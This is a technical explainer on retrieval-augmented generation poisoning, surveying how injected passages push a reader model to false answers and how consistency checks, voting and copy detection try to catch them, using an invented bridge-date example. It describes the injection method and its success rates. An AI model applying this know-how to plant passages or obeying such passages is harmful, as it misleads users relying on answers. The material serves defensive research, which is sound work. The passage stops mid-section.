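# Context consistency as a signal for detecting injected documents in retrieval-augmented generation

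## What an injected document is and what a detector can observe

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages retrieved from a document collection. Developers use RAG because a model's own knowledge contains errors and ends with its training data, whereas an operator can update the collection at any time. The collection may hold encyclopedia articles, news, company files or web pages, and anyone who can write to one of these sources can add text to the model's input. An injected passage (many papers say "poisoned") is one that an attacker wrote or altered to change an answer. A benign passage is one that no attacker has touched, whether or not it is accurate or useful.

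Some defences look for injected passages by checking consistency. They compare each retrieved passage with the others, or with the answers the model gives without that passage, and treat disagreement as a warning sign. Other methods instead treat unusually close agreement as the warning sign.

### From question to answer

Take the question "In what year did the Harlan Bridge open?" The bridge is invented, and the correct answer is 1931.

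Before users ask any questions, the operator splits the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector of several hundred numbers called an embedding. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, a component called the retriever embeds it too, scores every passage by how close its vector is to the question's, and returns the k highest-scoring passages, where k is often five. The software then puts these passages and the question into a prompt, and a language model, called the reader, writes the answer.

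The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (|u||v|). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some retrievers use the dot product alone, so a passage can score well just because its vector is long. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that using the dot product alone makes a system easier to attack, particularly for someone who knows the retriever's parameters.

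### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the standard threat model, the attacker can add text to the collection but can do little else. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker cannot see the existing texts or access the reader. It considers both an attacker who knows the retriever's parameters, since many retrievers are public downloads, and one who does not. *RAGuard* (2026) lists wiki edits, user-generated content and crawled web pages as ways to add text, and rules out access to the model weights, the users' questions and the prompt. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) lets the attacker choose the injected words but not change the retriever, the reader or the model that does the checking.

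Under these limits, a useful injected passage must meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. It has to rank among the top k for the target question, and it has to lead the reader to the false answer. The first condition makes detection harder because retrieval filters out most off-topic text, so nearly all the passages left to inspect are relevant to the question, whoever wrote them.

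*PoisonedRAG* introduced the setting that most later work uses, though its results are now dated. In 2024 Zou and colleagues inserted five passages for each target question into collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the system retrieved five passages per question (k = 5). The reader model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the figure was 97% with PaLM 2, a Google model since withdrawn. Five texts are less than 0.0002% of a collection of 2.7 million, but injected passages filled an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved slots (96%), which left almost no benign passages to compare them with.

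That result seems to depend heavily on the setting. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack in 2025 with GPT-4o-mini as the reader and cosine similarity in the retriever, it succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets. When they added texts containing the correct answers to the collection, the success rate fell to 11%, and a larger expansion reduced it to 3%. For most questions, the retriever had found only one passage with the right answer in the original collection. The added texts lowered the success rate mainly by displacing injected texts from the retrieved results. *ADMIT* (2025), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, criticizes earlier attacks for often assuming a context dominated by malicious text, and it reports successful attacks where at least half of the retrieved passages are clean.

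The key quantity for a consistency check is therefore the injected count, the number of the k retrieved passages that are injected for a given question. Retrieval determines this count, and the attacker does not fully control it. Li and colleagues wrote three injected passages per question and kept k at five. When the injected passages competed against a shortlist of only 50 benign candidates, at least one reached the reader for 94.1% of the targeted questions, and all three did for 52.9%. These shares dropped to 76.6% and 19.9% when the injected passages were placed in the full collection.

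The Harlan Bridge example covers cases from one injected passage to a majority. The four highest-ranked benign passages give, in order, 1931, no year, 1931 and 1931. Every injected passage gives 1947. Because k stays at five, each injected passage replaces the lowest-ranked benign passage still in the list. The table lists injected passages last for readability, but a real retriever could rank them anywhere.

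| Case | Injected count | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 | Passage 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1931 | no year | 1931 | 1931 | 1947 (injected) |
| B | 2 | 1931 | no year | 1931 | 1947 (injected) | 1947 (injected) |
| C | 3 | 1931 | no year | 1947 (injected) | 1947 (injected) | 1947 (injected) |

In case A, the correct year leads three passages to one. Case B is tied at two each, even though the attacker holds only two of the five slots, because one benign passage gives no year. In case C, the false year leads three to one. The injected passages in B and C are coordinated, meaning they support the same false answer.

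### False claims and planted instructions

An attacker might plant a false claim, such as a statement that the Harlan Bridge opened in 1947. It looks like any other sentence in a reference work, and only its content is wrong. The attacker might instead plant an instruction to answer 1947 regardless of what the other sources contain. Both can produce the same wrong answer, but a detector for one may be nearly useless against the other.

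In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to read the question together with the retrieved text and flag instructions that do not fit the question. On test data from the same generator as the training data, the model caught 99.4% of the malicious texts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. It flagged only two of 300 false-claim passages from *PoisonedRAG*, which is unsurprising because those passages contain no instructions. Before training, the model had flagged 14.3% of them, so learning to spot instructions made it worse at flagging these passages. Rai concludes that a system facing false claims needs a separate check of factual consistency.

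It is unclear whether planted instructions or false claims are more dangerous. Zou and colleagues reported 62% success for planted instructions on Natural Questions and 97% for false claims. In the 2025 benchmark, instructions succeeded 94% of the time and false claims 62%. The two tests used different readers, and the retriever also returned the planted instructions more often in the second.

Consistency checks mainly target false claims. They can also catch an instruction if it changes the answer, but comparing answers cannot detect an instruction that leaves the answer unchanged and causes harm elsewhere.

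### Four different tasks

Researchers use "defence" for four tasks that need to be measured separately. The first is detecting that a context, the whole set of k passages, is under attack. The second is locating the injected passages within it. The third is answering correctly despite them, which may not require knowing which passages they are. The fourth is tracing, which begins after the system has given a wrong answer.

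A method can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next. Li and colleagues built a filter that deletes the most closely related group of passages in the context. In its most aggressive setting, the filter is a poor detector because it removed something from 92% of attacked contexts and from 90% of benign ones. It is much better at locating injected passages, and removed all of them in 73% of attacks. Even so, filtering usually did not restore the correct answer. Among the questions on which the undefended reader had given the attacker's answer, 21% changed to the correct answer after filtering, and about 61% changed to some third answer. In case C, deleting the three passages that say 1947 would leave the reader with one mention of 1931 and a passage with no year.

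Tracing has an advantage over online detection because the wrong answer is already known. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that searches for the passages responsible after a user reports an answer with a feedback button. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, extend the search beyond the top k, because an injected passage ranked just below it could mislead the reader next time. Their method ranks the collection by similarity to the question and gives the reader successive batches of k passages, until half of the batches have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each passage in those batches, partly by how probable it makes the reported wrong answer. In their main tests, the method wrongly flagged at most 3% of the benign passages it examined and missed almost none of the injected ones.

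*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces further down, to the span of characters inside a passage, so an operator need not discard a long document because of one altered sentence. Cui and Liu state that their system is not an online defence. Results for such a system should not be compared with those of a detector that has to decide before anyone knows whether the answer is wrong.

### How researchers keep score

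Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the reader gives the attacker's answer. It can be computed over all targeted questions or only over exposed ones, meaning those for which the retriever returned an injected passage. Li and colleagues report 0.547 over all targeted questions and 0.576 over exposed ones. The gap is small because nearly every question was exposed. In their full-collection test, 76.6% of questions were exposed, and the rate over those was 0.513. The rate over all targeted questions would be about 0.39 if unexposed questions never produced the attacker's answer.

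Studies need a convention even for deciding whether the reader "gave" an answer. Many check whether the target string appears anywhere in the output, so a reply such as "1931, although one source says 1947" counts as both a correct answer and a successful attack. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns against ranking headline rates from different papers, for reasons like this and because attack budgets differ.

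Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked questions with the defence switched on. A system that refused every question would have an attack success rate and a clean accuracy of zero, so neither number means much alone. The aggressive filter of Li and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 0.576 to 0.167, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 0.328 to 0.192.

The false positive rate is the share of benign items that a detector wrongly flags, and it depends on whether the items are passages or questions. If a detector flags 2% of benign passages, independently of one another, and each question comes with five passages, about 10% of unattacked questions would have at least one passage flagged. The false negative rate is the share of injected items that the detector misses, and recall is the share it catches.

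All of these rates depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector acts. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked context gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Li and colleagues tried seven embedding models and got AUCs from 0.657 to 0.740, so in roughly three out of ten pairs of attacked and benign contexts, the benign one scored as more suspicious.

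### What a detector can compare

Most defences deal with an injected passage only after it has entered the collection. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that begin by planting content in the collection, but only four of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on guarding the collection or cleaning it up.

A detector that works after retrieval receives the question and the k passages, usually with their retrieval scores, and can compute embeddings for all of them. It can also call the reader repeatedly with all, some or none of the passages, as long as the operator accepts the extra computation. It does not have the correct answer, and it can identify who wrote a passage only if the collection records authorship.

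An operator that hosts the reader itself can also measure the reader's token probabilities and attention. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that answers under attack often had lower perplexity than benign ones, meaning that the reader assigned higher probability to the words it produced. A detector that flags high-perplexity answers would miss those attacks. The reader's attention, the weight it places on each part of its input, was a better signal because it concentrated on the injected documents.

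Cosine similarity between embeddings measures whether two passages are about the same thing, not whether they agree. For example, "The Harlan Bridge opened in 1931" and "The Harlan Bridge opened in 1947" contradict each other, but their embeddings will usually lie close together because the sentences share their subject and nearly all their words. A contradiction model is a natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to label a pair of statements as entailing, contradicting or neutral. It should label these two sentences as contradicting, and either of them as neutral towards a sentence about the bridge's paint. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) uses both tools in one detector, which checks pairs of passages for contradictions and measures how far each passage's embedding is from the average of the retrieved batch.

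A detector can measure consistency against three things. The first is the other retrieved passages. In case A, the injected passage contradicts three of the other four. In case C, it agrees with two and contradicts one, so how strongly a contradiction suggests injection depends on assumptions about how many slots the attacker holds. The second is the model's memory, which a detector can sample by asking the reader the question with no passages. The attacker cannot change this closed-book answer, but for an obscure bridge it may be a guess. The third is the answer the reader gives when one passage is missing. If the reader answers 1947 with all five passages and 1931 without the fifth, the false answer depended on that passage. In case C, removing any single injected passage leaves two others that still give 1947.

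## Why agreement can be evidence, and the premises it needs

In case A of the Harlan Bridge example, three passages give 1931 and one gives 1947. Most people would guess that 1947 is wrong, and anyone who knew that attackers could write to the collection might also guess that one of them planted it. That second guess needs four premises:

1. Benign passages usually answer the question, and usually give the same answer.
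2. An injected passage has to push a different answer if it is to do any harm.
3. Sources make their mistakes independently of one another.
4. Useful benign passages outnumber injected ones among the k that the retriever returned.

Benign passages do not always answer the question or agree with each other. One local history might give the year the builders finished the bridge and another the year it opened to traffic, and a detector would then flag a benign passage. If no benign passage gives a year, the detector has nothing to compare the injected passage with and misses it.

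The premise about different answers is almost true by definition when the attacker wants a false answer, but attackers can have other goals. An injected passage could slant the tone of a reply or make the reader refuse to answer, without contradicting any date.

Independence matters because the check counts passages. If one person wrote three of them, or three newspapers reprinted one report, the count overstates the evidence.

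When injected passages outnumber the useful benign ones, the check flags the wrong passages. In case C, the benign passage that gives 1931 is the one that contradicts most of the others. A detector that removed it would delete the correct answer and keep the attacker's three passages.

### What one more vote is worth

A simple model of witnesses quantifies this. Suppose each source gives the right year with probability r and each of m wrong years with probability (1 − r)/m. Sources err independently, all m + 1 years are equally likely to be right before any source is read, and passages that give no year do not count.

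Now compare 1931 with 1947. If 1931 is right, each passage that gives 1931 had probability r of doing so, and each passage that gives 1947 had probability (1 − r)/m. If 1947 is right, the two probabilities swap. A passage for 1931 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 1931 by r divided by (1 − r)/m, which is rm/(1 − r), and a passage for 1947 divides the odds by the same factor. Opposing votes cancel, so only the lead matters:

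odds of 1931 against 1947 = (rm / (1 − r))^(votes for 1931 − votes for 1947)

A passage that gives some third year is equally probable under both candidates and drops out.

With r = 0.7 and m = 10, the factor is 7/0.3, or about 23. A lead of two votes gives odds of about 544 to 1.

| Case | Votes for 1931 | Votes for 1947 | Odds if all sources are independent | Odds if one author wrote every 1947 passage |
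| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 544 to 1 for 1931 | 544 to 1 for 1931 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 | 23 to 1 for 1931 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 544 to 1 for 1947 | 1 to 1 |

In case C, the version of the model that treats passages as independent gives the false year a probability of 99.7%, even after allowing for the nine other years. That figure is too high because it counts three passages by one author as three votes instead of one. With that corrected, 1931 and 1947 get about 42% each. The false year's share is still too high, because the model treats the attacker as an ordinary source who is right 70% of the time.

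The factor depends heavily on m, the number of possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so the factor drops to 2.3 and a lead of two votes gives odds of just 5.4 to 1. Sources that are usually wrong can still be useful if their errors are spread over many different answers. With r = 0.3 and m = 10, each vote multiplies the odds by 4.3. The factor falls to 1, making votes useless as evidence, only when r = 1/(m + 1), which is 9% for ten wrong answers.

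Database researchers use the same model to combine conflicting records. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava gave each source its own accuracy and weighted its vote by the logarithm of the factor above. They also pointed out that errors may not be spread evenly, because an outdated value, or one similar to the true value, can be more common than other errors. If half of all mistakes about the bridge gave the same wrong year, a passage giving that year would multiply the odds that the year was right by 0.7/0.15, or 4.7, rather than by 23.

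The model estimates whether a passage is wrong, not whether an attacker wrote it. Four independent benign passages that each give a year will include exactly one mistaken passage 41% of the time at r = 0.7, and still about 7.5% of the time at r = 0.98. A detector that flags a passage whenever it is the only one that disagrees with the others would flag these honest errors. The first premise therefore has to hold much more strictly for picking out an injected passage than for picking the right answer by vote.

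### Juries, common causes and reprinted news

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the best-known result of this kind in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for voters who choose between two options, are each right with the same probability above one half, and are right or wrong independently. Under these premises, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem in 2001 to questions with many possible answers. Their voters need only be more likely to pick the right answer than to pick any particular wrong one, which is the same threshold as the break-even point of the witness model.

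Condorcet's independence condition is hard to meet because voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence. Two historians who have never met might both take the opening year of the Harlan Bridge from the same misprinted register. Independence can be recovered by treating that register as given, but then the competence condition fails, because the misprint makes each historian more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich (2008) analysed several notions of probability and concluded that none justifies both conditions at once.

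A later version of the theorem, which Dietrich proved with Kai Spiekermann, allows for this problem and requires only that voters be competent more often than not across different bodies of shared evidence. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy then levels off below certainty, at roughly the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. For retrieval, this suggests that retrieving fifty passages instead of five will not help much if the extra passages draw on the same few original sources.

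Passages from the news are often near-copies of one another. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a near-duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They call this a lower bound because their sample left out many of the matching articles. Of the 150 detected pairs they labelled, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

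This kind of copying affects honest passages as much as injected ones. If the three 1931 passages in case A all came from one almanac, they would count as only one piece of evidence, and the odds would drop from 544:1 to 1:1.

Language models can also treat copies of one report as independent confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people, with either one news report or three identical reprints from different invented outlets. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three. The larger phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. Adding a note that the three reports were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it. Newer models may do better, but a model can use a provenance note only if the system supplies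 one.

Removing duplicates before the reader sees them is an obvious remedy, and it works on lightly edited text. The detector linked 92% of reprints to their originals after the researchers removed the agency credit and first line and cut the ending. It linked none of the 200 articles that a language model reworded. These kept the facts and names but shared too few word sequences with the originals for the detector to match them.

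Whether sources are independent depends on where their information came from, which can't be determined from their wording or the number of outlets. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a judge model to trace each source's "evidence root", the original source of its support for a claim. Two newspapers that rely on the same press release have one root. Tracing roots is the right test in principle, but a retrieved passage often gives no hint of its root, and an attacker can invent one.

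### Does coherence indicate truth?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether agreement can make unreliable reports believable. C. I. Lewis gave the classic case in 1946, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Lewis wrote that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely", because a false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories. That number is m in the witness model.

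Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses could make them credible even if none had any credibility at the start. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, showed that Lewis was right if the dispute is stated in the usual terms of probability. If two reports are independent given the truth or falsity of a claim, and neither alone changes the claim's probability, then both together leave it unchanged too. In the witness model, a source with no credibility has r = 1/(m + 1), for which the factor is 1, so adding more such sources never changes the probability. Passages from a site that anyone can fill with random text would therefore add no evidence, however well they agreed.

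In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann argue that coherence makes no separate contribution to how far one should believe a set of reports. A more coherent set is therefore not always more likely to be true, even when other things are equal. In 2003 they constructed two sets of three claims each, one more probable when the sources are fairly unreliable and the other when the sources are more reliable. Whichever set a measure of coherence ranks higher, the other is more probable at some level of reliability. Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 with a case in which two witnesses give the same report and the prior probability of what they report varies.

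These results are consistent with counting votes, since with r and m fixed, and r above the break-even point, another independent agreeing report always makes an answer more probable. But they are evidence against treating a consistency score by itself as a measure of truth. A detector that compares two contexts by their coherence can rank them in the wrong order if it has no estimate of how reliable the sources are.

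Some philosophers dispute the impossibility results by questioning how they define independence or what they hold fixed. Others accept the results and look for a weaker connection. Staffan Angere's computer simulations found that, under almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually the more probable one. Olsson himself accepts the more modest claim that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs, which fits a detector that uses disagreement as a reason to look more closely. Both impossibility results hold even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible, but these conditions fail when an attacker writes several of the passages.

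### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Dong and colleagues tried to estimate independence from the data instead of assuming it. An item has one true value and many false ones, so two careful sources with no contact will often agree on the true value but rarely make the same mistake.

Suppose each source is wrong on 30% of items, each item has ten possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its values. Two independent sources will share a false value on 0.9% of items, while a copier and its original will share one on 24%. Shared true values distinguish the two cases much less well, because independent sources share them on 49% of items and a copier and its original on 66%. If the detector starts with a 20% probability that one source copied the other, one shared false value raises it to 87%, while one shared true value raises it only to 25% and five raise it only to 52%.

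This method needs the true values to detect copying but must account for copying to find them, so Dong and colleagues alternate between the two steps until the answers stop changing. In their worked example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources have copied a third. A plain majority vote gets three employers wrong. The first round also assigns an 87% probability to copying between the two best sources, because they share three values. Once the vote has marked those values as true, the probability falls to 18%, and the method gets four employers right. Adding an estimate of each source's accuracy corrects the fifth.

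The researchers also tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores. On 100 books they could check against the covers, majority voting was right for 71, voting with copy detection for 83, and voting with copy detection and accuracy estimates for 87.

A RAG detector has much less data to work with. The bookstores had records covering many books, and the researchers looked for likely copiers among pairs of stores that had at least ten books in common. A detector may have only five passages on one question, all from unfamiliar sources. In case C, the three injected passages share the year 1947, which is strong evidence of a common origin if the year is false but hardly any if it is true. Determining which applies would require already having the correct opening date of the bridge.

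An attacker can look independent even with a long record. In simulations with 25 other sources, Dong and colleagues added groups of falsifiers who all gave the same false value for one item. When the falsifiers also copied all their other values from a ringleader, even 1,000 of them could not get the false value accepted. When they copied only half of their other values and picked the rest at random, six were enough to get it accepted. Four were enough if the ringleader was accurate on everything else and the others copied 80% of their values.

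In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) returned to the problem with language-model agents, many of which run on the same base model and so make the same mistakes. She found that looking for shared errors fails when the dependent agents are the majority, as in case C. Their answers win the vote and count as true, so they appear to share no errors.

Her alternative does not use the current best guess about the truth. It discounts agents that run on the same base model, or that agree with each other very often, so that each such group counts as about one vote. With 13 agents and 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, this raised accuracy from 62.4% under majority vote to 71.6%. The largest group of related agents happened to be the weakest in the pool, so discounting it lost little. Across 2,852 smaller pools from four benchmarks, discounting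 helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish these cases without some known answers.

### Truth or a common author

Her result also applies to passages. A group of passages may agree because they all report the same fact or because one person wrote them, and a detector must treat that agreement as evidence either for or against the group. *RAGSentinel* (2026) treats it as evidence for the group and estimates the direction of a "benign majority consensus" among the passages' embeddings. *GuardRAG* (2026) does the opposite and prunes suspicious clusters. In its motivating measurements, the injected passages lay closer to one another than to the benign passages in 896 of 900 attacked questions.

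However, that regularity is measured on attacked questions, where we already know who wrote the cluster. Li and colleagues observe that benign passages about the same person, event or fact also cluster, which they call benign co-relevance. We would therefore expect a tight cluster from both a coordinated attack and a well-documented fact.

Better information about copying would help, but it would not be enough to separate true claims from false ones. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested rules for deciding which claims a group of agents should store in a common memory. One rule, which had access to the actual record of who had copied whom, refused every copied or reworded claim, whether true or false. When a second source restated a claim independently, the rule admitted it in 95% of configurations if it was false and 90% if it was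 true. Several attackers who wrote separately but agreed on the same lie would get past such a rule. Metales and colleagues call this collusion and describe it as an open problem.

### When no rule can work

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present RobustRAG, a defence that combines the answers the reader gives to separate groups of passages. They divide retrieved passages into useful benign ones, noisy benign ones that contain nothing helpful, and malicious ones. They argue that if the attacker can write anything, robust answering is possible only when the useful benign passages outnumber the malicious ones, and that otherwise even a human could not answer accurately from the passages alone.

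Noisy passages do not count towards this total, so the condition fails in case B, where there are as many injected passages as useful ones. A single injected passage is enough for a tie when the retriever finds only one passage with the right answer, as it did for most questions in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

A thought experiment shows why this limits every method that relies on the passages alone. In one world, the bridge opened in 1931 and an attacker wrote the two passages in case B that give 1947. In another, it opened in 1947 and an attacker wrote the two that give 1931. The five passages are identical in both worlds, so any rule that reads only those passages gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. Case C has a similar pair of worlds, one with three injected passages and one with a single injected passage. A rule that gives the right answer when one passage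 is injected therefore gives the wrong answer when three are.

The limit applies to an attacker with full control over the text. Real injected passages often carry traces, such as the unusual closeness that *GuardRAG* uses, and a detector that relies on those traces can succeed against a particular attack even when the condition fails. Its success is not guaranteed against an attacker who removes them.

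Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one malicious passage among ten. They argue that this is realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. In Li and colleagues' tests with five passages, injected passages often formed a majority, which suggests that the assumption does not hold for every collection.

The feasibility condition also depends on using only the passages' content. Xiang and colleagues exclude search rank and timestamps because an attacker can manipulate them. They also treat the prior knowledge of the model, or of a human, as "unavailable or unreliable", reasoning that nobody would need retrieval otherwise. That seems too strict, since a model can know something about a question without knowing enough to answer it alone. In the witness model, such knowledge multiplies the odds. If the reader's memory favours 1931 by 10 to 1, the odds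 for 1947 in case C drop from 544 to 1 to about 54 to 1, which still strongly favours the false year. If the detector also counts the three injected passages as one vote, the odds become 10 to 1 for 1931.

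## Agreement between answers drawn from separate passages

A reader that receives all five passages in one prompt does not tally the answers they support, so it may give one emphatic passage more weight than three plain ones. A planted instruction can also change how it treats the rest of the prompt. If the reader receives one passage at a time, each injected passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. In case A of the Harlan Bridge example, the reader would then answer 1931 three times, 1947 once and "I don't know" once, however persuasive the injected text was. The system still has to combine these answers into one.

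### Counting the passages that contain an answer

An early defence counted support for an answer without isolating the passages. In *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) relied on the fact that Wikipedia repeats a lot of information, so an attacker who alters one page will usually miss others. To find those other pages, they used GPT-3 to generate roughly ten differently worded questions with the same answer, then retrieved 100 passages for each question.

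A confidence test called Confidence from Answer Redundancy counts how many retrieved passages contain the predicted answer as a string. If more than five do, the system accepts the answer. If the answer to the original question fails the test, the system takes a majority vote among the passing answers to reworded versions of the question.

Weller and colleagues simulated attacks by replacing the correct answer with another name, date or number throughout whole Wikipedia articles. With 100 altered articles, their method raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 13.8% to 33.2%. The largest gain on Natural Questions was 14 points. Both figures cover only questions that the reader models, now long superseded, had answered correctly before the attack. When the researchers examined 20 correct answers given under the heaviest attack, they attributed 13 to the model's memory rather than to the passages.

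The method works less well for obscure subjects, which few pages mention. It also counts any repeated string, so six injected passages containing "1947" would pass the test. And because the reader processed 100 passages together, an altered one could change the answer before the count.

### Voting with keywords or probabilities

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024 and later revised, isolates the passages first and aggregates the answers afterwards. Its keyword version has five steps:

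1. Divide the k ranked passages into groups of ω neighbours. The default is ω = 1, so each passage is its own group.
2. Ask the reader the question once per group, telling it to say "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. Call the number of real answers n.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each one.
4. Keep the keywords whose count is at least min(αn, β), where α and β are settings the operator chooses.
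5. Give the reader the question and the surviving keywords, in alphabetical order and without any passages, and use its reply.

Counting keywords detects the agreement between "1931" and "It opened in 1931", which comparing whole strings would miss. Each answer adds at most one to a word's count, however often it repeats the word, so an attacker with k′ injected passages can raise any count by at most k′. The threshold is β when many groups answer and drops to αn when few do, so that the filter does not delete everything.

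For short answers, Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.2 and β = 3 with ten passages. In the bridge example, four passages give a year, so these settings would put the threshold at 0.8, and both years would pass it in all three cases. With α = 0.4, their setting for long answers, the threshold is 1.6. Only 1931 then passes in case A, and only 1947 in case C. Both years pass in case B, so the reader has to choose between them.

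Larger groups give the reader more passages to answer from, but leave fewer groups to outvote a corrupted one. With ω = 2, the groups in case B are (1931, no year), (1931, 1947) and (1947), so the attacker has a passage in two of the three. If the two injected passages had ranked first and second, they would have shared one group and been outvoted two to one. In the researchers' tests with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss in clean accuracy but reduced the share of questions with a guaranteed answer.

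A second version of RobustRAG combines predictions from the groups as it generates the answer. At each step, the reader computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word) separately for each group. The system adds each token's probabilities across groups. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the system outputs the token with the highest total. Otherwise it outputs the token the reader predicts without any passages.

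Suppose a year is one token and the reader is certain of each isolated answer. The totals in case A are 3 for 1931 and 1 for 1947, a gap of 2. In case B the gap is zero, so the system falls back on the closed-book answer. In case C the gap is 2 again, now in favour of 1947. A margin of 2 would block the false year in case C, but also the correct one in case A.

### When a lead is large enough

Because isolation limits what each injected passage can do, Xiang and colleagues can prove that some answers will survive any attack of a given size. The simplest proof is for a majority vote. An attacker who adds k′ passages pushes the k′ lowest-ranked benign ones off the list. If the leading answer among the remaining benign passages is ahead by more than k′ votes, it wins whatever the injected passages contain, because they can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up.

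| Injected count | Benign passages left | Votes for 1931 among them | Lead needed | Is 1931 certain to win? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (case A) | 4 | 3 | more than 1 | Yes |
| 2 (case B) | 3 | 2 | more than 2 | No |
| 3 (case C) | 2 | 1 | more than 3 | No |

The same reasoning applies to the probability version. Each group adds at most 1 to a token's total, so the leading token is safe when its gap exceeds η + k′. If the gap is somewhat smaller, the attacker may be able to force the closed-book token but no other, and the proof covers both possibilities. For the keyword version, the researchers identify the words the attacker could push over the threshold, try every combination of them, and record the worst final answer. They give up on questions with more than 15 such words.

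Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which even the worst possible answer is correct. With one injected passage among ten, it was between 26% and 38% on short-answer questions for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and about 70% on multiple-choice questions. It fell to zero with five injected passages.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, Mistral 7B with the keyword version had a certified accuracy of 38%, but it answered 72% of questions correctly in tests where one passage contained a planted instruction. It gave the attacker's answer 15% of the time. Without the defence, it answered 5% correctly and gave the attacker's answer 66% of the time. Some of the questions that make up the gap between certified and measured accuracy may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried, while others may be safe in ways the proof cannot establish.

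The certificate can be used to evaluate the defence but not to verify a live answer, because computing it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be benign. An operator sees only the retrieved list, which an attack may already have changed. Each injected passage in that list may have added a vote for the winner and displaced one for the runner-up. The observed lead must therefore exceed 2k′ for the operator to conclude that the same answer would have won without the attack. In case A the observed lead is two votes, which is too small even for k′ = 1.

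Plain voting on isolated answers also lowered attack success in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), though by less, from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. That implementation treats two answers as the same if their cosine similarity is above 0.85, so it could merge full-sentence answers that differ only in the year.

### Keeping the largest group that agrees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that RobustRAG throws away too much information when it reduces answers to keywords or probabilities. Their system uses isolated answers only to decide which passages to trust. It then gives the trusted passages, together and in full, to the model that writes the final answer.

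The reader answers the question from each passage alone, and the system drops any passage that yields "I don't know". A contradiction model then compares every pair of answers, and the system draws an edge between two passages if the model puts the probability that their answers contradict each other above 0.5. The exact threshold hardly matters, since the model's outputs are usually close to 0 or 1.

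The system next looks for the maximum independent set, the largest set of passages with no edge between any two of them. There is no known fast method for large graphs, but 20 passages have only about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. If several sets tie for largest, the system compares their best-ranked passages, then their second-best, and so on, and picks the set that ranks higher at the first difference.

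The table shows the results of applying this method and the keyword version of RobustRAG (with α = 0.4) to the bridge example. The second row for case B uses the same five passages in a different order.

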